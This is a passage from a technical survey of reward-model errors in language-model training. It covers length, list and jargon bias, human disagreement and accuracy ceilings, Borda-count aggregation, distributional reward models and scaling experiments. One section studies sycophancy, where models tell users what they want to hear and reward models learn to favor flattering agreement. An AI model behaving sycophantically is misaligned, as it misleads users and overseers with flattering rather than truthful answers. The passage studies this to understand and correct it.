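| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer response preferred | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
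|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, long answers to questions | People | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack, technical questions | Upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD, conversations | Automatic | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

In the WebGPT data, people chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one. But the correlation between length and the reward model's scores is 0.72, so length accounts for about half of the variation in those scores (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

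To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap for each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model learned little from them. The pairs it did learn were mostly ones in which the longer response had won. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer response higher. Length is easy to learn, and a small number of easy pairs seems to have shaped the scores for everything else.

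The researchers also trained policies on a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. Language models simulating human annotators preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for policies trained on the learned reward model. The simulated annotators may also have favored longer answers, so the small difference doesn't prove that the learned reward model captured nothing useful besides length.

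### Overweighting a feature and copying people

Two faults can make a reward model favor long answers. It may reward length more than people do, which causes errors on held-out votes that better training on the same kind of votes can reduce. Or it may copy the preferences of people who are themselves swayed by length. This bias agrees with the votes, so it can be detected only by testing the model against verified answers, and training on more votes of the same kind won't remove it.

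A reward model can easily seem to overweight a style when it has only learned how much people prefer it. Suppose people pick the bulleted version of an answer 60% of the time and nothing else distinguishes the two versions. A reward model that has learned this perfectly will score the bulleted version slightly higher every time. It then ranks the bulleted version first in 100% of pairs, although its scores imply the correct probability of 60%.

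Accuracy on the votes that a shorter response won has the same problem. If voters chose the longer response 60% of the time and nothing else predicted their choices, the best possible predictor would always pick the longer one and get every vote for a shorter response wrong. So although Starling-RM-34B matches 62.9% of all votes in PPE but only 39.2% of those that a shorter response won, this doesn't prove that it overweights length. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward matches 62.7% of the votes that a shorter response won and 59.3% of all votes, so it apparently gives length less weight than voters do. That probably hurts its accuracy on votes, but it has the best hard accuracy of the scalar models from 2024 in the RM-Bench table.

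RM-Bench can't distinguish the two faults, because its answer key is based on correctness and it has no human votes on the hard pairs. Many people might themselves choose a detailed wrong answer over a one-line correct one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it collected human judgments on the altered pairs.

The researchers studied length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 pairs of answers for each. A language model first rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared these two rewrites with each other so that a dislike of edited text would affect both equally. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers tested four scalar reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork's 2024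 preference data.

The reward models reproduced a human preference for lists. They gave the version with lists the higher score in 89.5% of pairs. People chose that version about as often, and the models and people disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. In the training data, when only one of two responses had lists, people had picked it 65.5% of the time. Whether this preference counts as a bias depends on the question, since a list can be easier to read than the same content in prose.

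The reward models overweighted jargon and vagueness. They favored both much more often than people did and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. With 100 pairs per feature, the margin of error is close to 10 points, so the true rate might be slightly below half, but a reward model that had simply learned people's tastes would disagree much less. The training data leaned only slightly toward jargon. When only one of the two responses contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. People may have chosen those responses for their expert content, which tends to come with technical terms. The reward models still favored jargon after the rewrites separated it from the content, although people no longer did.

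Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and 0.36 for a strong reward model. Length was an intermediate case. The reward models favored the padded version in 60.1% of pairs and often disagreed with people about which version in a pair was better.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. A reward model makes a sycophantic ranking error when it scores a response that agrees with a user's mistake above one that corrects it.

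Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then fitted a formula in which each feature raises or lowers the probability that people prefer a response:

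$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}$$

Here φ is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's fitted weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature shifted the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. People's choices therefore mildly favor sycophancy, and a reward model trained on them can learn the same preference.

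Sharma and colleagues also studied the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. In best-of-N sampling, it selected less truthful responses than the same model did when the researchers added a dialogue to its prompt in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. Only the prompt differed, so the model must have been able to distinguish more truthful responses from less truthful ones. Without the added dialogue, its scores gave that difference too little weight.

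*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared how validating preferred and rejected responses were in Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's data and Community Alignment, using a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate, so counting every preference for agreement as an error will overstate a reward model's errors.

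Bharadwaj and colleagues' flattery test used opinions, such as the suggestion that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so it measures taste rather than truthfulness. People chose the flattering version about half the time, trained reward models slightly less often, and prompted judges in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. Although the reward models chose flattery about as often as people did, they disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. Two unrelated sets of choices, each favoring flattery half the time, would disagree on 50%, so the reward models were poor at predicting where people would welcome flattery.

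### Remedies

The simplest remedy for length bias is to balance the training data. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one at each difference in length. On WebGPT, this eliminated the correlation between length and score, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, below the 55.7% achieved by always picking the longer answer. On Stack, the correlation also disappeared and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, which shows that the reward model could learn something besides length. On RLCD, balancing lowered accuracy by 7 points and barely reduced the correlation.

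Singhal and colleagues got better results from a different change to the data. They added pairs in which a rejected response to the prompt is labeled better than a preferred response to another prompt, so the reward model has to account for whether a response addresses the question. The correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets, though length still influenced the scores considerably. Accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 2.6 points.

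Another approach is to rate verbosity separately from correctness, as Nemotron-4-340B-Reward does, which should let developers ignore verbosity. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that the model's correctness ratings clearly separated right from wrong responses only in safety. In math and code, the ratings for the two groups overlapped heavily, so ignoring verbosity would not be enough to identify the wrong responses.

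To make rankings less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues changed the loss. Their training data, HelpSteer2, contains ratings, so the usual loss is the squared difference between the model's score r and the target score s. They added a penalty for giving a response y and its paraphrase y′ different scores:

$$\text{loss} = (r(y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(y) - r(y'))^2$$

With α set to 10, training penalizes a difference in score between paraphrases ten times as heavily as an equal error in the rating. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model that used the paraphrases only as extra examples. The table shows accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs and on the altered ones.

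| Domain | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty roughly halves the drop in accuracy on Chat and Chat-Hard, though some of the improvement comes from lower accuracy on the unaltered pairs. On altered pairs, the penalty raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points in three domains and lowers it by 2 in safety, which HelpSteer2 doesn't explicitly cover. It also helps with many kinds of changes that weren't used in training, including typing errors and misleading instructions. The penalized model still loses 16 points when reasoning pairs are altered. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also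 uses reWordBench to compare a training method, CROME, with standard training.

Bharadwaj and colleagues built counterfactual training pairs to target particular features. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the original preferred response as the winner. Further training on these pairs, mixed with ordinary Chatbot Arena comparisons, reduced disagreement with people by 22.8 points on vagueness, 17.1 on jargon and 3.4 on length. RewardBench scores hardly changed.

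The same training increased the reward models' disagreement with people on the other two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models hadn't overweighted either feature before this training, so teaching them to avoid it pushed them away from people's choices. Developers therefore need human judgments on each feature before they try to correct for it.

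Curated data has produced the largest gains on RM-Bench. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, an early example trained on data built to counter known biases, reached 50.2% on hard pairs in 2024, only a few points above the first Skywork model. The V2 models, trained on pairs that the Skywork team filtered with human help, scored higher. Those with up to 2 billion parameters got 55% to 60% on hard pairs, those with 3 to 4 billion got about 68%, and the best got 93.5%. RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, so these scores don't show whether curation also reduced the preference for jargon and vague claims that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in models trained on the earlier Skywork data.

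## How often people disagree and the ceiling that sets

People who compare the same two responses often choose differently, so no reward model can match every human vote. Some of the reward model errors counted in the developers' reports and on PPE are therefore unavoidable, and the rate at which people agree with each other gives a rough estimate of how many.

### Measured agreement rates

Developers measure agreement by giving some pairs to more than one person. Two people who chose at random would agree half of the time.

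| People | Material | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers, OpenAI 2020 | Summaries | 72% |
| A labeler and a researcher, OpenAI 2020 | Summaries | 77% ± 2 |
| Two researchers, OpenAI 2020 | Summaries | 73% ± 4 |
| Two screened labelers, InstructGPT | Responses to varied prompts | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Two unscreened labelers, InstructGPT | Responses to varied prompts | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| An Anthropic researcher and a crowdworker | Conversations | About 63% |

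The summary figures come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which excludes every comparison in which either person was indifferent. The researchers' agreement with each other ranged from about 65% when both summaries came from one policy to about 80% when a person wrote one of them. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed with each other. Discussion may have revealed details that one of them had missed, or one may have deferred to the other.

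In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, people chose one of four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. When the texts were summaries of Reddit posts, two labelers agreed 46% of the time and two researchers agreed 61%.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers they hadn't screened agreed with each other more often than the labelers they had screened. The unscreened labelers only evaluated finished policies, which may have differed more from each other and so been easier to choose between.

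Bai and colleagues measured Anthropic's 63% agreement between their own researchers and the crowdworkers. Wang and colleagues, who built the diffusion reward models, cite it as agreement between annotators, but two crowdworkers might agree more or less often than that.

Newer datasets can appear to show almost perfect agreement. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgments on each of more than 40,000 pairs of responses for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, using a scale from −3 (first much better) to 3 (second much better). They report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and the weighted version counts larger disagreements more heavily.

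The researchers calculated kappa after keeping only the three most similar judgments on each pair and dropping pairs where even those three differed widely. Suppose five people answer −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The procedure keeps 1, 2 and 2, so the pair enters the dataset as a clear preference although two of the five people chose the other response. Without such filtering, kappa is 0.389 for the earlier HelpSteer2 ratings and 0.268 for MultiPref, another set of human preferences (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Diverging Preferences*).

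### From agreement to a ceiling

Let q be the share of people who prefer the more popular response in a pair, so q is at least 0.5. The best possible predictor always picks the more popular response, and it matches a randomly chosen person with probability q. The accuracy ceiling is this predictor's accuracy on a test set, which is the mean of q over all pairs.

Two randomly chosen people agree if both pick the more popular response or both pick the other one. The agreement rate a is therefore the mean of q² + (1 − q)². Writing q as ½ + d makes the relationship easier to see:

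$$\text{ceiling} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \text{mean}(d), \qquad a = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\text{mean}(d^2)$$

An agreement rate fixes the mean of d² but not the mean of d. For a given agreement rate, the ceiling is highest when people are equally divided on every pair. It is lowest when every pair is either unanimous (d = ½) or evenly split (d = 0). This gives the range

$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

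For InstructGPT's screened labelers, the agreement rate a is 0.726, and the ceiling lies between 72.6% and 83.6% because different patterns of disagreement can produce that same rate. The ceiling is 83.6% if labelers split 83.6 to 16.4 on every pair, and 72.6% if they are unanimous on 45.2% of pairs and evenly split on the rest.

A reward model can predict a person's choice better than another person can, because it can learn which response more people prefer, while any individual sometimes holds the minority view.

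The range holds only if the people judge independently and come from the same population as those who labeled the test set. Each test label must also be one person's vote, and the agreement rate must be measured on pairs similar to those in the test set. The ceiling applies only to predictors that aren't given the voter's identity. A personalized model could exceed it by identifying which users are in the minority.

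Anthropic's 63% is the agreement rate between researchers and crowdworkers, so it doesn't meet the requirement of a single population. If it were the agreement rate between two crowdworkers, the ceiling would be between 63% and about 75.5%. Because it compares two populations, only the lower limit holds. Crowdworkers might all agree with each other and differ from the researchers on 37% of pairs, in which case a perfect predictor of crowdworkers would score 100%.

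### Reported accuracies beside the ceiling

The table compares these ranges with the accuracies that the same developers reported.

| Test pairs | Agreement rate | Accuracy ceiling | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries from OpenAI's reinforcement-learning policy | 60% | 60% to 72% | 62.3% |
| Summaries from models trained on human-written ones | 69% or 71% | 69% to 82% | 69.7% and 70.8% |
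| InstructGPT responses | 72.6% | 72.6% to 83.6% | 72.4%, or 69.6% on unseen labelers |
| Anthropic conversations | About 63%, between two groups | At least 63% | About 72% |

OpenAI's reward models predicted labelers' preferences about as well as one labeler predicted another's. The models had almost no room to improve if most disagreement came from pairs of responses that split labelers evenly, but they could have gained another 10 to 12 percentage points of accuracy if labelers were moderately divided on every pair.

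The truth probably lies between these extremes, because some pairs divide people more than others. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two examples from the summary comparisons, one that split 22 votes evenly and another in which all 22 went to the same summary. Meta's reward model was also far more accurate on clear preferences than on weak ones, as we would expect if q varies widely.

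For Anthropic's data, the reward model's accuracy is a better guide to the ceiling than the agreement rate. If the model really predicts 72% of new votes correctly, the ceiling is at least about 72%. On a sample of about 320 pairs, Bai and colleagues also found that their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned only from crowdworkers. This could happen if the model learned the popular choice, which averages out individual crowdworkers' deviations.

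The same reasoning applies to PPE, which has only one vote per pair and therefore no agreement rate. The best score on PPE is 79.8%, so if its pairs didn't leak into training data, the ceiling is at least about 80%. The formula then implies that visitors to Chatbot Arena agree with each other at least 68% of the time. In that case, disagreement would cause at most about 20 points of error, and at least about half the errors of a reward model that scored 60% would have another cause.

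Researchers can estimate a ceiling more directly from repeated votes, but the estimate is too high if they use the same votes to find the popular response and to test the prediction. If people are evenly split on a pair and three of them vote, the winning side gets 75% of the votes on average, though nobody could predict a new vote more than 50% of the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which studies emotion labels, avoids this by estimating from half of the annotators and testing on the other half. The paper treats a model score above the estimated ceiling as a warning of leaked labels, mismatched conditions or a ceiling set too low, not as superhuman performance.

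### Majority labels

Some test sets label each pair by a majority of several votes. This raises the ceiling if the majority picks the more popular response more often than a single vote does. For three votes, the majority picks it with probability 3q² − 2q³, where q is the probability that a single vote does. The table shows the results of this formula, and of the corresponding one for five votes, for the two extreme patterns that fit an agreement rate of 72.6%.

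| Votes behind each label | People equally divided on every pair | Every pair unanimous or evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.6% | 72.6% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 72.6% |
| 5 | 96.6% | 72.6% |

Collecting more votes doesn't help when people are evenly split between two responses, because neither response is more popular. A test set with majority labels can still have a low accuracy ceiling if it contains many such pairs.

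In OpenAI's work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77% when they replaced one labeler's choice with the most common choice of three. Assuming labelers and researchers came from one population, agreement should have risen to 78% if people split in the same proportion on every pair of summaries, and stayed at 72% if they all agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. The ceiling for predicting a single vote on these summaries is therefore probably closer to 83% than to 72%, so disagreement would account for a little over half of the reward model's errors. This is only a rough inference, since the researchers had trained the labelers and may have had somewhat different preferences.

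### Reasons for disagreement

If disagreement came only from carelessness, more votes would remove it. Zhang and colleagues looked for other causes by examining individual judgments from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 that had previously been released only in combined form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four judgments each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five each.

The researchers counted a pair of responses as having diverging preferences if people chose opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This happened on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then sorted a sample from each dataset by the cause of disagreement. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages below don't add up to 100%.

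| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift. The two answers were 356 and 53 words long, and a reasonable person could prefer either. Another user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's qualities, while the other imitated its command prompt. People disagreed about what this request meant, and only the user who wrote it could have said which reading was right.

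Assigning examples to these categories takes judgment. When three of the researchers sorted the same examples, their kappa was just under 0.6, which indicates moderate agreement. Still, errors played a part in only 14% to 24% of cases, so careful fact-checking would leave most of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues similarly found, while building the Skywork data, that some preferences were ill-defined or not shared by everyone, even with a structured procedure.

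Wang and colleagues reanalyzed the same two datasets in 2026. They found opposing judgments, including slight ones, on 45.6% of MultiPref pairs, but the harmlessness judgments all matched for 87% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 43% of responses, and 24% of responses received both low and high ratings.

Asking more people makes it more likely that at least one dissents, so the 45.6% is not the rate at which two people disagree. If all four people expressed a preference on every pair, this share would be consistent with a ceiling anywhere from 74% to 86%. But MultiPref allows ties, and with only three decided votes per pair, the range would be about 70% to 81%.

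In tests by Zhang and colleagues, reward models scored 64% to 66% on 500 MultiPref pairs. These scores are below both ranges, so disagreement among people probably doesn't explain all of the models' errors. But the gap between these scores and 70% is about as large as the sampling error on 500 pairs, so the evidence is inconclusive.

### Training on contested pairs

Disagreement also matters for training, since developers could drop contested pairs. To test the effect, Gooding and Mansoor trained four 13-billion-parameter reward models on OpenAI's summary comparisons. Each model used 2,000 pairs selected in a different way: the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, a set matching the full dataset's spread of agreement, and a random sample.

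The model trained on pairs with all levels of agreement was the most accurate on 1,267 held-out pairs, and the one trained on pairs with the lowest agreement was clearly the least accurate. When people are evenly split on a pair, its label is nearly random, so a model can learn little from it. Training only on unanimous pairs wasn't best either, possibly because too many of them have obvious differences.

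The choice of pairs also affected which qualities the reward models' scores reflected. Gooding and Mansoor compared these scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using Kendall's rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones).

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
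| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Training on the pairs with the highest agreement matched experts most closely on factual consistency, while training on pairs with the full range of agreement did better on coherence and relevance. A developer who keeps only unanimous pairs may therefore get a reward model that catches clear faults but is worse at choosing between two sound responses. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI similarly found that leaving out low-confidence labels, or labelers who agreed less with the researchers, generally didn't improve accuracy and often reduced it.

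### Confidence on divided pairs

A well-calibrated reward model should give two responses similar scores when people are evenly split between them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models they trained on majority labels from MultiPref. On pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, the response a model scored higher had an average probability of 0.79. The average was about as high on pairs where preferences diverged, and it was 0.66 on pairs that most people had called ties. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had higher averages, at 0.84 on the clear preferences and 0.76 on the ties.

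Training on every individual judgment made the scores less extreme, with averages of 0.67 on clear preferences and 0.58 on ties, but it didn't help the model distinguish divided pairs from clear ones.

This can be consistent with the good calibration that Anthropic reported, because calibration is an average over many pairs. Suppose a model gives the response it favors a 0.7 probability of being preferred in each of a group of pairs, and people unanimously agree with it on 40% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 60%. The model is right 70% of the time, as its scores predict, but it is underconfident on the unanimous pairs and overconfident on the split ones.

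### Pooled raters and the Borda count

When people disagree for consistent reasons, a reward model trained on all their choices has to combine them into a single ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that ranking is. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the person's identity or the instructions they followed.

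Bradley–Terry training provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs of responses, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score.

In a hypothetical group of users, 60% rank short answers first, medium second and long third. The other 40% rank medium first, long second and short third.

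| Answer | Share preferring it to short | Share preferring it to medium | Share preferring it to long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores the medium answer highest because that answer has the highest average, although 60% of users prefer the short one. The model's accuracy on the three pairs is 40%, 60% and 100%, or 66.7% on average. Ranking the short answer first would give 73.3%, the ceiling. Combining two groups of users in this way during training can therefore keep a reward model below the ceiling even with unlimited data.

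Many people would consider the medium answer a sensible compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more troubling example, a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and slightly dislike reading about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. The other 20% need the information badly. If mentioning the grants reduces the benefit to each high-income student by 1 unit and increases it for each low-income student by 20, the average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But the answer that mentions the grants wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it lower.

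Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The Borda count does give that ranking if individual variation follows the same well-behaved random pattern for every response, in which case treating disagreement as noise is harmless. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views decide the outcome. Because the Borda count can reward strategic voting, labelers who want to influence the model may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

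The researchers used Anthropic's data, in which some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness, to test the effect of hidden context. They also collected pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher.

| Training data | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs | Harmful response scored higher |
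|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

Combining the two kinds of label lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 4.4 points compared with training on helpfulness alone. The combined model still ranked a quarter of the jailbreak pairs in the wrong order.

### Reward models that predict a distribution

A scalar model can represent a divided audience only by giving the two responses similar scores. It then has no way to distinguish two answers that everyone finds about equally good from two that people feel strongly about in opposite directions. Several researchers therefore train reward models to predict a range of scores for each response. The most common version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

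$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is 92%. If both standard deviations are 3 instead, it falls to 59%.

These models detect disagreement better than scalar models do, but they are hardly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured detection by how often a model rated a pair that people disagreed on as more divisive than a pair with high agreement. Random guessing would score 0.5.

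| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, method of Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, method of Zhang and colleagues | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

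The older method ignores ties and the strength of preferences, and it lost more than 10 points of accuracy on these datasets. Using that information brought accuracy back up to the scalar model's level, but no higher. This is expected, because knowing that people are evenly split doesn't help predict which side the next person will take.

The extra information can still help a developer avoid risky responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution instead of its mean. With a model that predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores, this reduced the share of jailbreak pairs ranked wrongly from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The ordinary scalar model ranked 25.1% of the jailbreak pairs wrongly and was 68.2% accurate on helpfulness.

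The diffusion models of Wang and colleagues can predict rating distributions of any shape. For helpfulness, their predictions were an average of 0.80 rating points from the distribution of people's ratings, compared with 1.03 for a single score. The models predicted separate clusters of scores for 63% of responses that had received both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of responses on which people roughly agreed, so separate clusters are only a weak sign of disagreement.

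The model's accuracy on RMB's helpfulness pairs rose from 80.8% to 88.1% when it skipped the 30% of pairs it was least certain about. This gain may not require a full distribution, because a calibrated scalar model also becomes more accurate when it skips pairs with similar scores. When the model had to choose on every item, lowering the scores of responses with uncertain predictions improved best-of-N results by less than 0.4 points.

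Comparisons alone don't determine the size of the predicted spread, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the probabilities in the formula unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding two labels for each response, one recording whether it exceeds a low standard of quality and the other whether it exceeds a high one.

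If the low standard is 0 and the high one is 1, a response with an 84% chance of exceeding the low standard and a 50% chance of exceeding the high one must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. Fang and colleagues report better results than other methods on four datasets with divided preferences. But they took the quality labels from other reward models and prompted judges, so the predicted spread may partly reflect those models' judgments instead of differences between people.

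### Verified answers

The ceiling from human disagreement doesn't apply to tests with verified answers. Whether a program passes its unit tests doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a perfect reward model would score 100% if the answer key had no errors. Human disagreement therefore can't explain why reward models did little better than chance on GPQA pairs in PPE.

Wang and colleagues found that annotators' ratings for correctness in HelpSteer2 differed by at least two points for 42% of responses, almost as often as their ratings for helpfulness. This disagreement limits how well anyone can predict a particular person's rating, but it doesn't make the right answer to a math problem uncertain.

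Human mistakes can still cause errors on these tests through the training labels. But if labelers pick the wrong answer 20% of the time and their mistakes are random, a reward model with enough data can learn to rank the right answer first, because the correct choices outnumber the mistakes. The model learns only the mistakes that most labelers share, such as trusting a confident tone.

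## Training experiments on data, scale and distribution shift

Human disagreement accounts for only some reward model errors. Researchers look for the causes of the rest by changing one part of training, such as the model's size or the source of the labels, and seeing which test scores improve.

### Model size and number of comparisons

In 2023, Meta trained reward models of several sizes on increasing amounts of the comparisons it was collecting for Llama 2. Accuracy on Meta's held-out comparisons generally rose with both model size and data, and had not leveled off at the largest amount of data.

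*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment at Qwen, Alibaba's language model team. The researchers took about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and labeled the answer with more net upvotes as better. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tracked the models' loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

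| What the test labels reflect | Test sets | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaws in plausible responses | 3 | Improves steadily | Improves steadily | Improves steadily |
| Verified answers | 6 | No improvement | Improves slightly on two, worsens on harder ones | Improves on all |
| Preferences of people or GPT-4 | 3 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The researchers also measured accuracy after further training on HelpSteer2, a set of about 7,000 human comparisons. The table shows results on the parts of PPE, adjusted for length and formatting.

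| PPE test | 7B | 72B | 72B, trained on Stack Exchange first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 63.6% | 70.2% | 75.0% |
| MATH | 71.0% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 56.3% | 57.7% | 59.6% |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 72.2% | 70.5% | 78.8% |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 58.8% | 59.2% | 63.6% |

With training on HelpSteer2 alone, the tenfold increase in size mainly improved results on knowledge. Training first on Stack Exchange added 7 to 8 points on math and code but only 2 on human votes.

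### Why more forum votes barely improved preference scores

Wang and colleagues suspect that their reward model learns style preferences that conflict with those of the judges for some test sets. Early in training, the model got 82% of held-out Stack Exchange pairs right when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same while accuracy on the second kept rising, so the model was relying less and less on length. On a test set whose judges favor long answers, that change can increase the loss even if the model is getting better at judging content.

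To test this explanation, they combined the difference in reward with differences in style, and fitted the weights to the labels in each test set:

$$R = \alpha\,[r(A) - r(B)] + \beta_1 z_1 + \dots + \beta_4 z_4$$

The four z terms are differences in length and in the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. With this adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted Chatbot Arena votes better than the 7-billion-parameter model did, but more training still didn't reduce the loss. The adjustment hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, where the loss was also flat. Style therefore helps explain why the largest model had no visible lead, but not why additional data didn't help. Simple overconfidence is also unlikely to be the cause, because fitting α corrects for scores that are too far apart overall.

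The researchers also point to noisy labels, since people disagree about what makes an answer useful. Noise limits how low the loss can go, but these models had probably not reached that limit on Arena votes. Skywork's best reward model matches 79.8% of the same votes, 11 percentage points more than the best result in *WorldPM*, although leaked test pairs could account for part of that lead.

A third possibility is that the extra Stack Exchange votes taught the reward model a lot about that community's preferences but little more about anyone else's. Accuracy on held-out Stack Exchange votes did keep rising with size and data. Meta's curves rose too, and there annotators following the same guidelines labeled both the training and test data. Stack Exchange votes also partly reflect whether an answer is correct, which could explain why they helped so much with math and code.

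### Curated and uncurated pairs

Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, studied label quality with a pool of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote some or all of the text in over 99% of the pairs. Pooling public datasets didn't help. A reward model trained on all the popular ones averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 for the best single dataset.

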